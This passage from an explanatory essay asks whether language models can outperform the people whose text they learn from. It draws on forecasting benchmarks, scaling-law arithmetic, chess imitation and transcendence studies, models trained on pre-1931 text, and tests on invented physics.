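The comparison between AI systems and superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, is more disputed. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and came from people working largely alone, though superforecasters normally discuss and update their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute also acknowledges that its human baseline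 grows less reliable with time.

Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the market prices they see. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had beaten the price they were given, after allowing for the number of tests. The superforecasters hadn't either, so the market questions aren't good evidence that AI systems or superforecasters can improve on the market price.

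The blogger Scott Alexander concludes that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional forecasting questions, though the Metaculus evidence supports "equals" more strongly than "beats". In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), he names conditional questions as an open challenge, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. The forecasting systems also search the news and often combine several models, so next-token training explains only part of their performance.

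### What a rare skill is worth

Whatever abilities these systems have, how strongly does pretraining reward such skills? Suppose that one token in 100,000 requires a superhuman skill, and that the skill saves one nat each time. Saving one nat means multiplying the probability of the right token by e, or about 2.72, for example from 20% to 54%. The average loss then falls by

(1 / 100,000) × 1 = 0.00001.

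For comparison, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula to the losses of more than 400 models:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The first term estimates the entropy of text. The second and third terms are the extra loss from the network's limited size and from limited data. DeepMind's model Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, for which the formula gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94.

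With 1% more data, the third term shrinks by a factor of 1.01^0.28. *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the data from the original paper's graphs and got a better fit with different numbers. The table gives the sums for both versions.

| | Original fit, 2022 | Refit, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss due to limited data | 410.7 / D^0.28 = 0.1632 | 2085.43 / D^0.3658 = 0.0752 |
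| Reduction of this term with 1% more data | 0.278% | 0.363% |
| Fall in the total loss | 0.00045 | 0.00027 |
| Compared with the rare skill's 0.00001 | 45 times | 27 times |

Under the original fit, learning the rare skill lowers the average loss about as much as training on 300 million extra tokens of ordinary text, or 0.02% of Chinchilla's training data. Under the refit, the figure is about 500 million tokens. The formula describes models from 2022 and a particular mixture of text, so the numbers for a current model would differ, but a skill this rare would still barely affect the average loss.

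A network could still learn the skill. Chinchilla's training data would contain 14 million tokens on which the skill helps, and each one contributes to the gradient. If a partial version of the skill already helps (unlike with hidden parity), those contributions add up. But the same weights also predict the other 99,999 tokens in every 100,000, and a network of limited size lowers its loss more by getting slightly better at those. The average loss also reveals little about rare abilities, since two models could differ by only 0.00001 in their loss when one has the superhuman skill and the other doesn't.

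### Which skills come first

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) turned this competition between skills into a theory in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that a network's ability consists of many separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks, and that it learns the most frequently useful ones first. They also suppose that usefulness falls off by a power law, so that the skill in place k on the list helps on a share of tokens proportional to

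1 / k^(1+α).

Once a network has learned the first n skills, the loss it could still avoid is the sum of the contributions from all later skills. This sum is roughly proportional to 1/n^α. The total loss can therefore fall smoothly even if the network learns each skill suddenly.

To test the idea, Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on hundreds of small hidden-parity tasks at once, with some tasks appearing far more often than others. The networks learned the more common tasks first. They learned each task quite abruptly, but the average loss fell smoothly. The researchers also looked for separate skills in real language models by grouping tokens that affected the weights in similar ways. One group consisted of tokens that continue a numerical sequence.

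We can combine the theory with the formula for Chinchilla by assuming that the number of skills a network can hold is proportional to its number of weights, which makes α 0.34, and that every token depends on exactly one skill. A skill that helps on one token in 100,000 would then be about the 2,100th that a network learns, and one that helps on one token in a billion would be about the two-millionth. Halving the loss due to a network's limited size would take 7.7 times as many weights. These numbers depend entirely on the assumptions, but they illustrate how quickly the list of skills lengthens as the skills get rarer.

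The order in which models learn skills doesn't depend on what people can do. Models learn early to predict which words a web author is likely to use, because this helps constantly, even though people are worse at it than small models. They learn to factorise numbers late, if at all. They could also be late to learn a skill that any child has, if it rarely affects what people write.

The theory's weakest assumption is that skills are separate. One mechanism can help predict many common tokens and also make rare skills possible. For example, keeping track of quantities helps a network predict recipes, invoices, football reports and laboratory notes. If this lowers the loss by 0.1 nats on one token in a hundred, the average loss falls by 0.001 nats, a hundred times as much as it did with the rare skill. A network that has learned to track quantities to predict invoices may need to learn little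 more to predict the outcome of an experiment.

BrainBench gives this reply some support. Neuroscience results make up a tiny share of the text that general models learn from, yet models with 7 billion weights predicted them better than neuroscientists. Bansal and colleagues found something similar with reasoning. As they raised the amount of reasoning from the lowest setting to the highest, the share of variation that Claude Opus 5.5 explained rose from 35% to 49%, so a general ability to think through a problem helped with a narrow kind of forecast. (That ability came partly from later stages of training, and more reasoning did not help the two weakest models.)

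But the models that couldn't chain two birth-year look-ups showed that a network doesn't automatically combine its abilities. Whether it learns a rare superhuman skill along with common ones therefore depends on how much of that skill consists of parts the network already uses, and on whether training connects them, which we can't work out from a general formula for the loss.

### Changing the supply of text

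A network needs a lot of text to learn a skill that rarely helps it predict the next token. If it needs 10,000 useful examples, a skill that helps on one token in 100,000 requires a billion tokens, which is little by current standards. A skill that helps on one token in a billion requires 10 trillion tokens, and one that helps on one token in 100 billion requires 1,000 trillion.

People may not have written that much. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. They projected that developers would use it up between 2026 and 2032 if training sets kept growing as before. Developers can train on the same text several times, and Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* that up to four passes are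 almost as good as new text. The benefit fades after that, and repetition provides no new cases of a rare skill.

Developers can also choose text in which the skill matters more often. If the skill saves one nat on one token in every hundred, it lowers the average loss on that text by 0.01 nats, a thousand times as much as before. This fits Luo and colleagues' finding that a general model's lead over the experts grew after further training on neuroscience papers.

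Developers can even select individual tokens to train on. In *Rho-1* (2024), Lin, Gou and colleagues trained a reference model on high-quality text, then trained another model only on tokens whose loss was much higher than the reference model's, which suggested that it still had something useful to learn from them. On mathematical web pages, this raised accuracy on nine sets of problems by up to 30 percentage points compared with ordinary training. So the reward for a rare skill is small partly because training averages over ordinary web text, which developers don't have to do.

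Developers can make a rare skill as common in the training data as they like by adding synthetic text, which is text generated by a model or another program. But training on synthetic text can also make models lose rare patterns. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before. The unusual parts of the original text vanished first, and later models became steadily worse. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) showed in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that this mostly doesn't happen when developers keep the human text and add the synthetic text to it.

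Synthetic text can teach skills that people lack, as long as someone can produce correct examples. A simple program can multiply random primes and print the product first, as in "8051, 83, 97", so a developer could fill a training set with factorisation problems without knowing how to factorise. The same method works for any problem that is easy to construct from its answer. It doesn't work for predicting the result of an experiment that nobody has done, unless the experiment can be simulated.

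## Can an imitator outperform the people it imitates?

A network trained on human chess games mostly plays at human level when a program samples each move from the network's predicted probabilities. If the program instead always plays the most probable move, it can sometimes beat every player whose games were in the training data.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues named this effect in *Transcendence* (2024) and gave the first controlled demonstration of it. They define a model as transcending its sources if its average score on a task is higher than the best source's.

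### Why the commonest move can beat every player

Suppose that, in a given position, each player chooses the best move 40% of the time and each of three worse moves 20% of the time. A network trained on their games learns these probabilities. If the program samples its moves from them, it plays the best move 40% of the time, as the players do, but if it always chooses the most probable move, it plays the best move every time.

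A setting called temperature controls how strongly a program favors the most likely options. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the example, the best move's probability rises to 57% at a temperature of 0.5, to 84% at 0.25 and to 99.7% at 0.1. At a temperature near zero, the program almost always chooses the most likely option.

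In the setting that Zhang and colleagues analyse, a model can't transcend its sources without a lower temperature. They assume that k players contribute equally to every kind of position and that the network copies their mixture perfectly. If R₁, R₂, …, R_k are the players' average scores, then

score of the copy = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_k) / k,

and an average can't be higher than the largest number in it.

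Always choosing the most common move makes a model play worse when that move is a mistake many players share. Suppose that half the players fall for the same tempting capture, 40% find the best move and 10% play something else. A program that samples from this mixture finds the best move 40% of the time, while one that always chooses the most common move makes the bad capture every time.

Zhang and colleagues proved that sampling at all low enough temperatures beats the best player if and only if always choosing the most common move does. The outcome therefore depends on how often the most common move is the best one. If it is best in 60% of positions and a shared error in the rest, always choosing it scores 60%. That beats every player if they each score 40%, however many there are. But if even one player among thousands scores 75%, the model doesn't beat the best player, even though that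 player hardly affects the mixture of moves the model learns.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that one expert is enough to produce the effect if the expert's mistakes are random, like the pupil's occasional 54 for 7 × 8. At a low temperature, a model of this pupil always writes 56.

With several experts, the rule can work even if each one usually gets the answer wrong. Suppose two players each find the best move 45% of the time and otherwise make an error, always the same one for a given player but different between the two. Each player's most common move is then a mistake, but in an equal mixture of the two players, the best move has a probability of 45% and each error only 27.5%.

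### What happened with real players

Zhang and colleagues took about a billion games that people had played on the chess site Lichess. They trained three networks, each with 50 million weights, on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The networks received each game as a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", without a board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each network then played 300 games against Stockfish at three reduced levels, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

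At a temperature of 0.001, the network with a cap of 1000 reached a rating of about 1450, and the one with a cap of 1300 reached about 1500. A player rated 450 points above an opponent can expect to score about 93% against them. These two networks exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, and the one trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't exceed its cap at all.

To find out where the improvement came from, the researchers used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning throughout 100 games played by the network with the lowest cap. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised this chance by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, and by more than five points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players do reasonably well until they blunder at a critical moment, and that different players blunder in different ways. The network still chose the move Stockfish ranked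 best only 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. So the most common move among weak players is often not the best one, but avoiding their rarer blunders raised the network's rating by hundreds of points.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the effect failed at 1500 because stronger players' choices are too similar. A 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who makes them. In common positions, players' choices did vary less in the collections with higher caps. But most middlegame positions occur only once, so the comparison mainly covers openings and endgames.

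The network's size doesn't seem to explain the failure. Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, later tested the released 1500 network alongside Chess-GPT, a network of the same size that also reads games as text. Chess-GPT was stronger by 140 points. (Badanin's ratings come from games against a weakened Stockfish, and the networks could choose only legal moves, so they aren't comparable with ratings on Lichess.)

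The team behind an earlier project, Maia, had noticed the same effect. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, by Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, describes nine networks, each trained on players near one rating between 1100 and 1900. It reports that every Maia plays above the level of its sources, and compares the weakest to a committee of 1100-rated players whose mistakes tend to average out. That version's Lichess profile page listed a rating of 1510 in rapid games. Lichess rated the version trained on 1900-rated players only 1686 in blitz, which is below its sources and contradicts the team's claim. The time limits differ, so this is weak evidence, but it also suggests that averaging helps less as the sources get stronger.

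Maia also shows that people share many of their errors. In one position, Maia's networks predict that players choose a tempting but wrong pawn move until they reach a rating of about 1500. Even when someone gives away a queen, Maia predicts the exact mistake more than a quarter of the time, according to Microsoft Research's *The human side of AI for chess*. It couldn't do this if weak players' mistakes were random.

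Players also have individual habits. After further training on one person's games, some versions of the model predicted that person's moves up to 65% of the time, compared with about 50% before. Given a set of ten games, such versions could also identify which of 400 people had played them 86% of the time. Averaging across players removes the mistakes that come from personal habits, but not the mistakes that players share.

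At any single step, averaging can't produce a move that few people would choose, but it can achieve more over many steps. Someone who gets each step right 80% of the time completes 40 steps without a mistake about once in 7,500 attempts. If the right step is always the most common choice, a model that always makes that choice succeeds every time. The result could be a game or a proof that none of the people it imitates would have managed, though every step would be familiar. Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond a human expert's ability.

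### Learning from the right people

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this averaging effect skill denoising and describes it as one of three ways a model can outperform its sources. The second is skill selection, in which the model learns each subject mainly from people who know it. The third is skill generalization, in which the model combines what different people know to answer a question that none of them could answer alone.

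Abreu and colleagues tested all three with a knowledge graph, a network of facts such as who governs a place or where someone died. The graph had about 25,000 invented people, places and things, and 54,500 facts about them. Simulated experts, who each knew only some of the facts, wrote paragraphs about them, and the researchers trained existing language models on these paragraphs. Because the facts were fictional, the models couldn't have learned them before this training.

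In the denoising test, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and made random errors about the rest. With 100 experts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero, but only about 20% at temperature 1. About 20 of the experts know the answer to a given question. If the other 80 spread their answers over 50 wrong names, each wrong name gets fewer than two votes on average. With only five experts, typically just one would be right, and a vote couldn't show which one.

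Selection can work without a lower temperature. Suppose that a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer every question in their own field correctly and 20% of those in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, each scores 60%. If they wrote equally often about both subjects, a copy of the mixture would also score 60%. But if the lawyer writes 90% of the text about law and the cryptographer 90% of the text about cryptography, the copy scores

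0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 20% = 92%.

This doesn't conflict with the earlier proof, which assumed that everyone contributes equally to every subject. For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues proved that a copy can outperform both only if

average of (r_a − r_b) × (g_a − g_b) > 0,

where r is an expert's expected score on a question and g is the expert's share of the text about it. In other words, the better expert on a question must tend to be the one who writes more about it. In the example the average is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If the lawyer were better at everything and also wrote most of the text, the average would be positive, but the cryptographer's contributions would only drag the copy below the lawyer's level.

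In the experiment, each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in certain areas. The model became almost perfectly accurate when there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. Its accuracy fell as they wrote more about what they didn't know. On the internet, selection should therefore work well for technical subjects that few outsiders discuss, and badly for subjects where misconceptions are popular.

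Users can also tell a model whom to imitate. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes Maia-3, a newer version of Maia trained on players of all levels. Maia-3 takes both players' ratings as part of its input, so one network can play like a beginner or a strong player, depending on the rating it is given.

On a question within one field, selection can at best match the source who knows the field best. Selection alone can therefore outperform the best individual people only at tasks that need several kinds of expertise, such as the ten-subject exam.

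Sutskever suggests asking a network what a person wiser than any real one would do. This goes beyond selection, because no such person contributed to the training text. Zhang and colleagues mention that something similar worked with Decision Transformer, a network trained on sequences of actions and the rewards they earned. It could do better than its best training example when asked for a higher reward. This is only possible if the network has learned a relationship between actions and rewards that extends beyond the examples.

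### Answers that no source could give

To test generalization, Abreu and colleagues gave each expert a separate area of knowledge and asked questions that joined two areas. One expert might know who wrote a film and another which award that writer had received, but nobody in the training data could connect the film to the award. The training data included 80,000 other two-step facts, each from within a single expert's area.

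When the model had to answer immediately, it got 34% of the new questions right. Always naming the most frequent answer of the right type would have scored 20%. The model knew nearly all the individual facts, so it had trouble combining them, much like the models that couldn't chain two birth-year look-ups.

Accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-step examples. Describing the single facts in several ways raised it from 34% to 37%, but rephrasing the two-step examples made no difference.

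Abreu and colleagues give a theoretical reason why a model should learn to combine facts. A table of every two-step answer in the training data would need 80,000 entries, while a model that looks up one fact and then another needs only the 54,500 single facts and a procedure for chaining them. If training favours the simplest solution, the model should learn to chain facts once there are enough examples. By this count there were enough, unless the chaining procedure is very complex, yet the model failed on about two-thirds of the questions. Evidently, either training favours simplicity less than the argument requires, or gradient descent often fails to find the simple solution.

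Accuracy rose above 60% when the model used a chain of thought, naming first the film's writer and then the award. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns generalization back into selection, since each written step is a fact that some expert knew. The distinction between the two therefore matters less in practice, because a model that can write out its steps may combine facts from its sources into a conclusion that none of them had reached.

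Of the three modes, only generalization produces knowledge that none of the sources had, and it was also the least reliable. Even the new answers it produced followed directly from facts already in the training text. Abreu and colleagues leave "skill discovery" outside their framework, and finding out whether models can make real scientific discoveries requires different tests.

### Learning from a stronger player

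An imitator can also become very strong by copying something stronger than people. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took the positions from 10 million human chess games and had the chess engine Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken a single computer about 24 years. They then trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict these estimates rather than the players' moves. It has the architecture of a GPT-style network but predicts a chance of winning instead of the next token. To play, a program uses the network to rate each legal move and picks the highest-rated one, without looking ahead.

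The network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. Its teacher was rated 2713 against programs, so the network would be expected to score about 8% against it. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap between the network's two ratings: people often resign lost games that programs would play out, programs may punish tactical mistakes more severely, and people and programs rarely play each other. The network also had some help, because when it rated at least five moves as practically certain to win, Stockfish could choose among them. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid calling such networks grandmasters because nobody has tested them in games with long time limits.

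Monroe and colleagues narrowed the gap in 2026 with a network of 191 million weights that treats each square of the board as a token. It learned from games that the engine Leela Chess Zero had played against itself while searching ahead. In a tournament where the rating of Ruoss and colleagues' largest network was fixed at 2299, the new network reached 2374 by playing the move to which it gave the highest probability, with less than a fiftieth of the computation. It reached 2466 when it evaluated every legal move. An older version of Leela that searches ahead had scored 2858 in Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, so the new network, too, is probably still well below the engine whose games it learned from.

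Badanin tested several of these networks, and one of his own, against the same opponent, a Stockfish limited to a nominal rating of 2000.

| Network | What it learned from | Weights | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' 1500 network | Human games, players up to 1500 | 51 million | 1733 |
| Badanin's CHSM8 | Human games, players of 1800 and above | 210 million | 1837 |
| Maia-3, asked to play at 2800 | Human games, all levels | 79 million | 2271 |
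| Ruoss and colleagues, small | Stockfish's estimates | 9 million | 2403 |
| Ruoss and colleagues, medium | Stockfish's estimates | 136 million | 2584 |
| Ruoss and colleagues, large | Stockfish's estimates | 270 million | 2505 |

Ratings based on a single opponent are rough, and in Ruoss and colleagues' own tournament, their large network ranked above the medium one. Still, the smallest network trained on Stockfish's output did better than Maia-3, which has almost nine times as many weights.

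Copying top players' moves brought no comparable gain. Badanin took a version of CHSM8 rated 1890 and further trained 14 copies, each on one top player's games. Twelve stayed within the margin of error of the original's rating, one exceeded that margin by a single point, and the copy trained on Hikaru Nakamura's games lost 40 points. Stockfish's estimates cover every alternative move in hundreds of millions of positions, whereas a top player leaves only thousands of games, which show the moves the player chose but not why the alternatives were worse.

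A student that copies a searching engine falls short for at least two reasons, according to Miłosz and colleagues. The moves that a search examines most are only a rough guide to the best move for a player that can't search. The student also trains on positions from games played with search, but its own weaker moves soon lead to positions unlike those. Still, the student often comes close. When a network like that of Monroe and colleagues failed a puzzle, the winning move was its second choice 71% of the time.

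Ruoss and colleagues consider their method unlikely to produce a player much stronger than its teacher, Stockfish. The amateurs in Zhang and colleagues' data made many different mistakes, which a network could average out. Stockfish makes far fewer, so a network that imitates it has little to gain from averaging and plays worse wherever it copies inexactly. To surpass such a teacher, a network needs other information about which moves are good, such as the results of games against itself.

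## Can a model reach ideas that its training text lacks?

A model can't always reach a new scientific theory by combining known facts, because such theories often need a concept that nobody has written down. To test whether a language model can supply such a concept, researchers could train it only on text from before a famous discovery and see whether it makes the discovery.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known version of this test on 17 February 2026. According to the Indian Institute of Science's *Fireside Chat* (2026), he would train a system on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it produced general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis said that today's systems clearly couldn't do this and that we are "still a few years away" from one that can. His test compares a system with the best individual person, since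 almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed it too.

A more detailed proposal, the Einstein Test, is designed to keep hindsight out. The developers hand over their system before a committee chooses a historical breakthrough, so the developers can't prepare for it. The committee collects everything known before the breakthrough, and the testers describe the problems of the time without pointing out the clues that later turned out to matter. The system may ask for experiments, and a team supplies the results if the experiment was possible at the time. To pass, the system must produce a theory formally equivalent to the historical one, or a better one.

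### Models trained on old text

Several teams have built models for such tests. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained one on text from before 1900. His model card, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, lists 3.29 billion weights and 22 billion tokens. After pretraining, Hla trained the model further on physics texts. He then used reinforcement learning on observations that the physics of the time couldn't explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. The model's task was to explain why nineteenth-century physics failed in these cases. The task didn't include discovering the failure, which was a large part of what the original discoverers achieved.

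The model mostly failed, according to 张 (2026) in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. When Hla described the photoelectric effect, one of the model's answers suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses. That resembles Einstein's 1905 idea that light comes in packets, but Isaac Newton had described light as a stream of particles two centuries earlier, so the model may have been repeating an old idea. Einstein also gave a formula that ties the energy of each packet to the light's frequency, and the reported answer contains no similar formula. Hla also gave the model the elevator thought experiment that led Einstein towards general relativity. More often than not, the model produced plausible-sounding physics with no real grasp of how the phenomena were related.

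*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model, released in April 2026, with 13 billion weights and trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. That text contains no computer programs, because digital computers did not yet exist. The researchers showed their models a few working functions in the programming language Python and then asked for new ones, allowing 100 attempts at each problem. The models trained on old text solved far fewer problems than models trained on the web, though they improved slowly with size. Every correct answer was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. One example encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests some understanding of inverse functions.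 They may be right, but a lucky edit is hard to rule out when the model has 100 attempts.

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a third model, TypewriterLM, on 54 billion tokens and gave all three models the same tests. Guessing would score about 25% on the two multiple-choice tests in the table.

| Model | Text up to | Weights | School science | Everyday situations | Earlier events recalled |
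|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hla's GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 32.3% | 5.6% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 36.1% | 6.2% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 49.8% | 34.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 48.8% | Not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 65.9% | Not tested |

Some of the gap comes from the tests. When Luo, Shinnick and colleagues rewrote the questions about everyday situations in the prose of the 1800s, GPT-1900 rose to 36% and Qwen3-4B fell to 54%. Levine and colleagues compared talkie with a model that had the same architecture and amount of computation but learned from the modern web. The modern model did better on average, but its lead roughly halved once they removed questions about things unknown in 1930. The quality of the text also matters. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions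 of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%.

A model that barely beats guessing on school science is not a serious candidate for discovering general relativity, so its failure tells us very little about stronger models. GPT-1900 can also take in only 2,048 tokens at once, perhaps 1,500 words, which leaves little room for a long argument. DeepMind's formula for the loss gives a rough idea of the distance. By that formula, limited size and data cost GPT-1900 about 0.76 nats per token, talkie 0.41 and Chinchilla, a model of 2022, 0.25. (The formula describes modern text, so the first two figures are probably too kind.)

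A success would be much stronger evidence than a failure. If a small model had worked out general relativity after training on text that didn't contain it, neither size nor memorization could explain the result, and larger models could presumably do the same.

### Keeping the future out

It is hard to remove all later information from training text. Levine and colleagues trained a classifier to remove documents with signs of a later date, yet talkie could still identify Franklin D. Roosevelt as president in 1936 and name laws he had signed. It could also give information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later information can enter through misdated documents and through modern introductions or footnotes in old books. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues traced two leaks in their model, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals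 that the library had catalogued under the year of their first issue.

A rise in a model's loss on descriptions of events after its cutoff is weak evidence that no later text leaked into its training data. Researchers often use this check because the loss should rise if the model has never read about those events. But *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese with a cutoff of 1840, found a similar rise in models that had no such cutoff, including one whose training collection contained the work used for the test.

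Asking about later events directly is a better check, but its reliability depends on how well the model recalls its training text. By a lenient standard, talkie recalled about 0.9% of the later events that Luo, Shinnick and colleagues asked about, and by a strict one almost none. By the strict standard, it also recalled only about a third of the events from before 1931, which its training text could legitimately cover. A model with such poor recall could have been trained on a leaked account of relativity and use parts of it without being able to answer a question about it.

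### Physics that no text describes

Testing models on invented physics avoids the problem of leaks, because the training text can't contain the laws of a world someone has just made up. Zhang (July 2026) tried this with three commercial models in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*. Each model read 10 to 12 plain descriptions of what happens in a world, proposed rules to explain them, rewrote the rules so someone else could apply them, and predicted new cases. Every stage began in a fresh session with only the model's own earlier answer. Zhang forbade terms from modern physics, such as "energy".

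In the first world, force is proportional to speed instead of acceleration (F = mv), so a steady push gives a steady speed and a body stops as soon as the push ends. The second follows Aristotle's physics, in which heavy bodies fall faster and fire rises to its natural place above. Aristotle's theory is historical, but the text models train on mostly describes it as wrong. In the third, called Decay World, every measurable quantity in a closed system, such as the swing of a pendulum or the temperature of a cup, shrinks by 1% per second. The table shows how many of each model's five runs passed.

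| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = mv | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotle's physics | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 of 15 |
| Decay World | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 15 |

The pass rules were strict. In the F = mv world, GPT-5.5 found the right rules and applied them correctly in all five runs, but three runs failed because the list of rules was repetitive or badly organised. If repetition and poor organisation had not counted, nine of the 15 runs would have passed. In Decay World, a run needed four correct numbers as well as correct rules. The models got 37 of the 60 numbers right and never predicted a change in the wrong direction. If each number had an independent 62% chance of being right, only about 14% of runs would get all four right.

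Models usually got the wrong numbers by using ordinary physics. Suppose a weight on a spring swings 10 centimetres to each side. After 100 seconds in Decay World, the swing has shrunk to 3.7 centimetres. But a model that applies a 1% loss per second to the spring's energy gets 6.1 centimetres, because the size of the swing depends on the square root of the energy. Models also often described how each kind of object decayed without identifying the single rate that applied to all of them. When Zhang asked them to review their own work, they reported no mistake in at least two-thirds of the runs that contained one.

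These models can therefore form a correct hypothesis about an unfamiliar world from a dozen observations, though not reliably, and what they already know interferes. The task was easier than real discovery in one important respect, because Zhang knew the rules and chose observations that pointed to them, while a scientist has to decide which of countless observations matter. It is also unclear how many physicists would pass under the same conditions. By December 2026, the models tested were several months behind the best ones.

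An AI model of orbits also failed to find one law for many cases. 张 reports that Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues gave it several simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. It came up with a different, wrong law of gravity for each system.

### Is there a leap that language models can't make?

In *LLMs can't jump*, Tom Zahavy (2026) attributes such failures to an inability to perform abduction, one of three kinds of inference distinguished by the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Deduction applies a known rule to a case, induction finds a rule that fits many cases, and abduction invents an explanation for something surprising. Zahavy argues that language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of the abductive leap that a new theory requires.

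General relativity is his main example because observations gave little reason to seek a new theory of gravity. Experiments had confirmed, to about one part in a billion, that a body's resistance to acceleration is proportional to the pull of gravity on it. Newton's theory explained almost everything else. The one known anomaly was a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to a hypothetical planet called Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no errors to reduce. Deduction could not have produced the theory either, because the necessary premises were missing.

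Einstein reached a new idea by imagining a physicist in a closed elevator accelerating through empty space. If the physicist lets go of several objects, they all seem to fall at the same rate, just as they would under gravity. Einstein concluded that the two situations are physically equivalent. Zahavy believes that Einstein reached this conclusion by simulating a bodily experience, and that a model trained on text can't do the same. Zahavy suggests giving AI systems simulated worlds in which they can act and experiment.

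Zahavy is right that planetary data alone would not have pushed a learning system towards general relativity. But a model doesn't need a training signal for every idea, and Einstein had none for this one. Training can teach general ways of forming explanations, which the model then applies in a chain of thought without any change to its weights. Zahavy also grants that Einstein began with a conflict between theories. Newton's gravity acted directly at a distance, whereas the newer theory of electromagnetism relied on fields. Zahavy finds it plausible that a modern AI could detect such a conflict in the literature. Data did play a part later. By his account, Einstein's 1913 theory failed to explain Mercury's orbit, and getting that orbit right helped confirm its successor.

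The claim that the leap to new ideas requires a body rests largely on Einstein's descriptions of how he thought. Those descriptions are interesting evidence about one man, but his elevator thought experiment fits into a short paragraph, and a reader can follow it without having stood in an elevator. In theory, the architecture doesn't limit a network to human-level intelligence, so Zahavy's claim must be that training on text doesn't produce a network that can make the leap, which only experiments can settle.

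The evidence so far suggests that Zahavy overstates the case. Zhang's models sometimes found unfamiliar rules from very few observations. In *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery* (2026), the historian Mark Humphries reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra formed its own hypotheses while working on an open historical problem. In May 2026, an AI refuted a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mullainathan regards the refutation as a real conceptual advance, though one that combined ideas already in the literature. None of these results comes close to a new theory of gravity, so Zahavy could reply that the largest leaps are still out of reach.

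His history also reveals a weakness in Hassabis's test. In 1907 Einstein had the idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent, and he had published it by 1911, so a system trained on text up to 1911 could read it there. The system would mainly have to find the right mathematics, and Zahavy thinks a current model could plausibly derive the theory if given Einstein's physical assumptions. A test of whether a system can come up with the idea itself needs training text that ends before 1907.

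### Facts that appear only once

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, look for a limit in the statistics of the training text. Their key quantity is the monofact rate, the share of training documents whose fact appears nowhere else in the data. It estimates how much remains unseen. If 20 of the last 100 birds in a birdwatcher's notebook belong to species recorded there only once, the next bird has roughly a 20% chance of belonging to a species not yet in the notebook.

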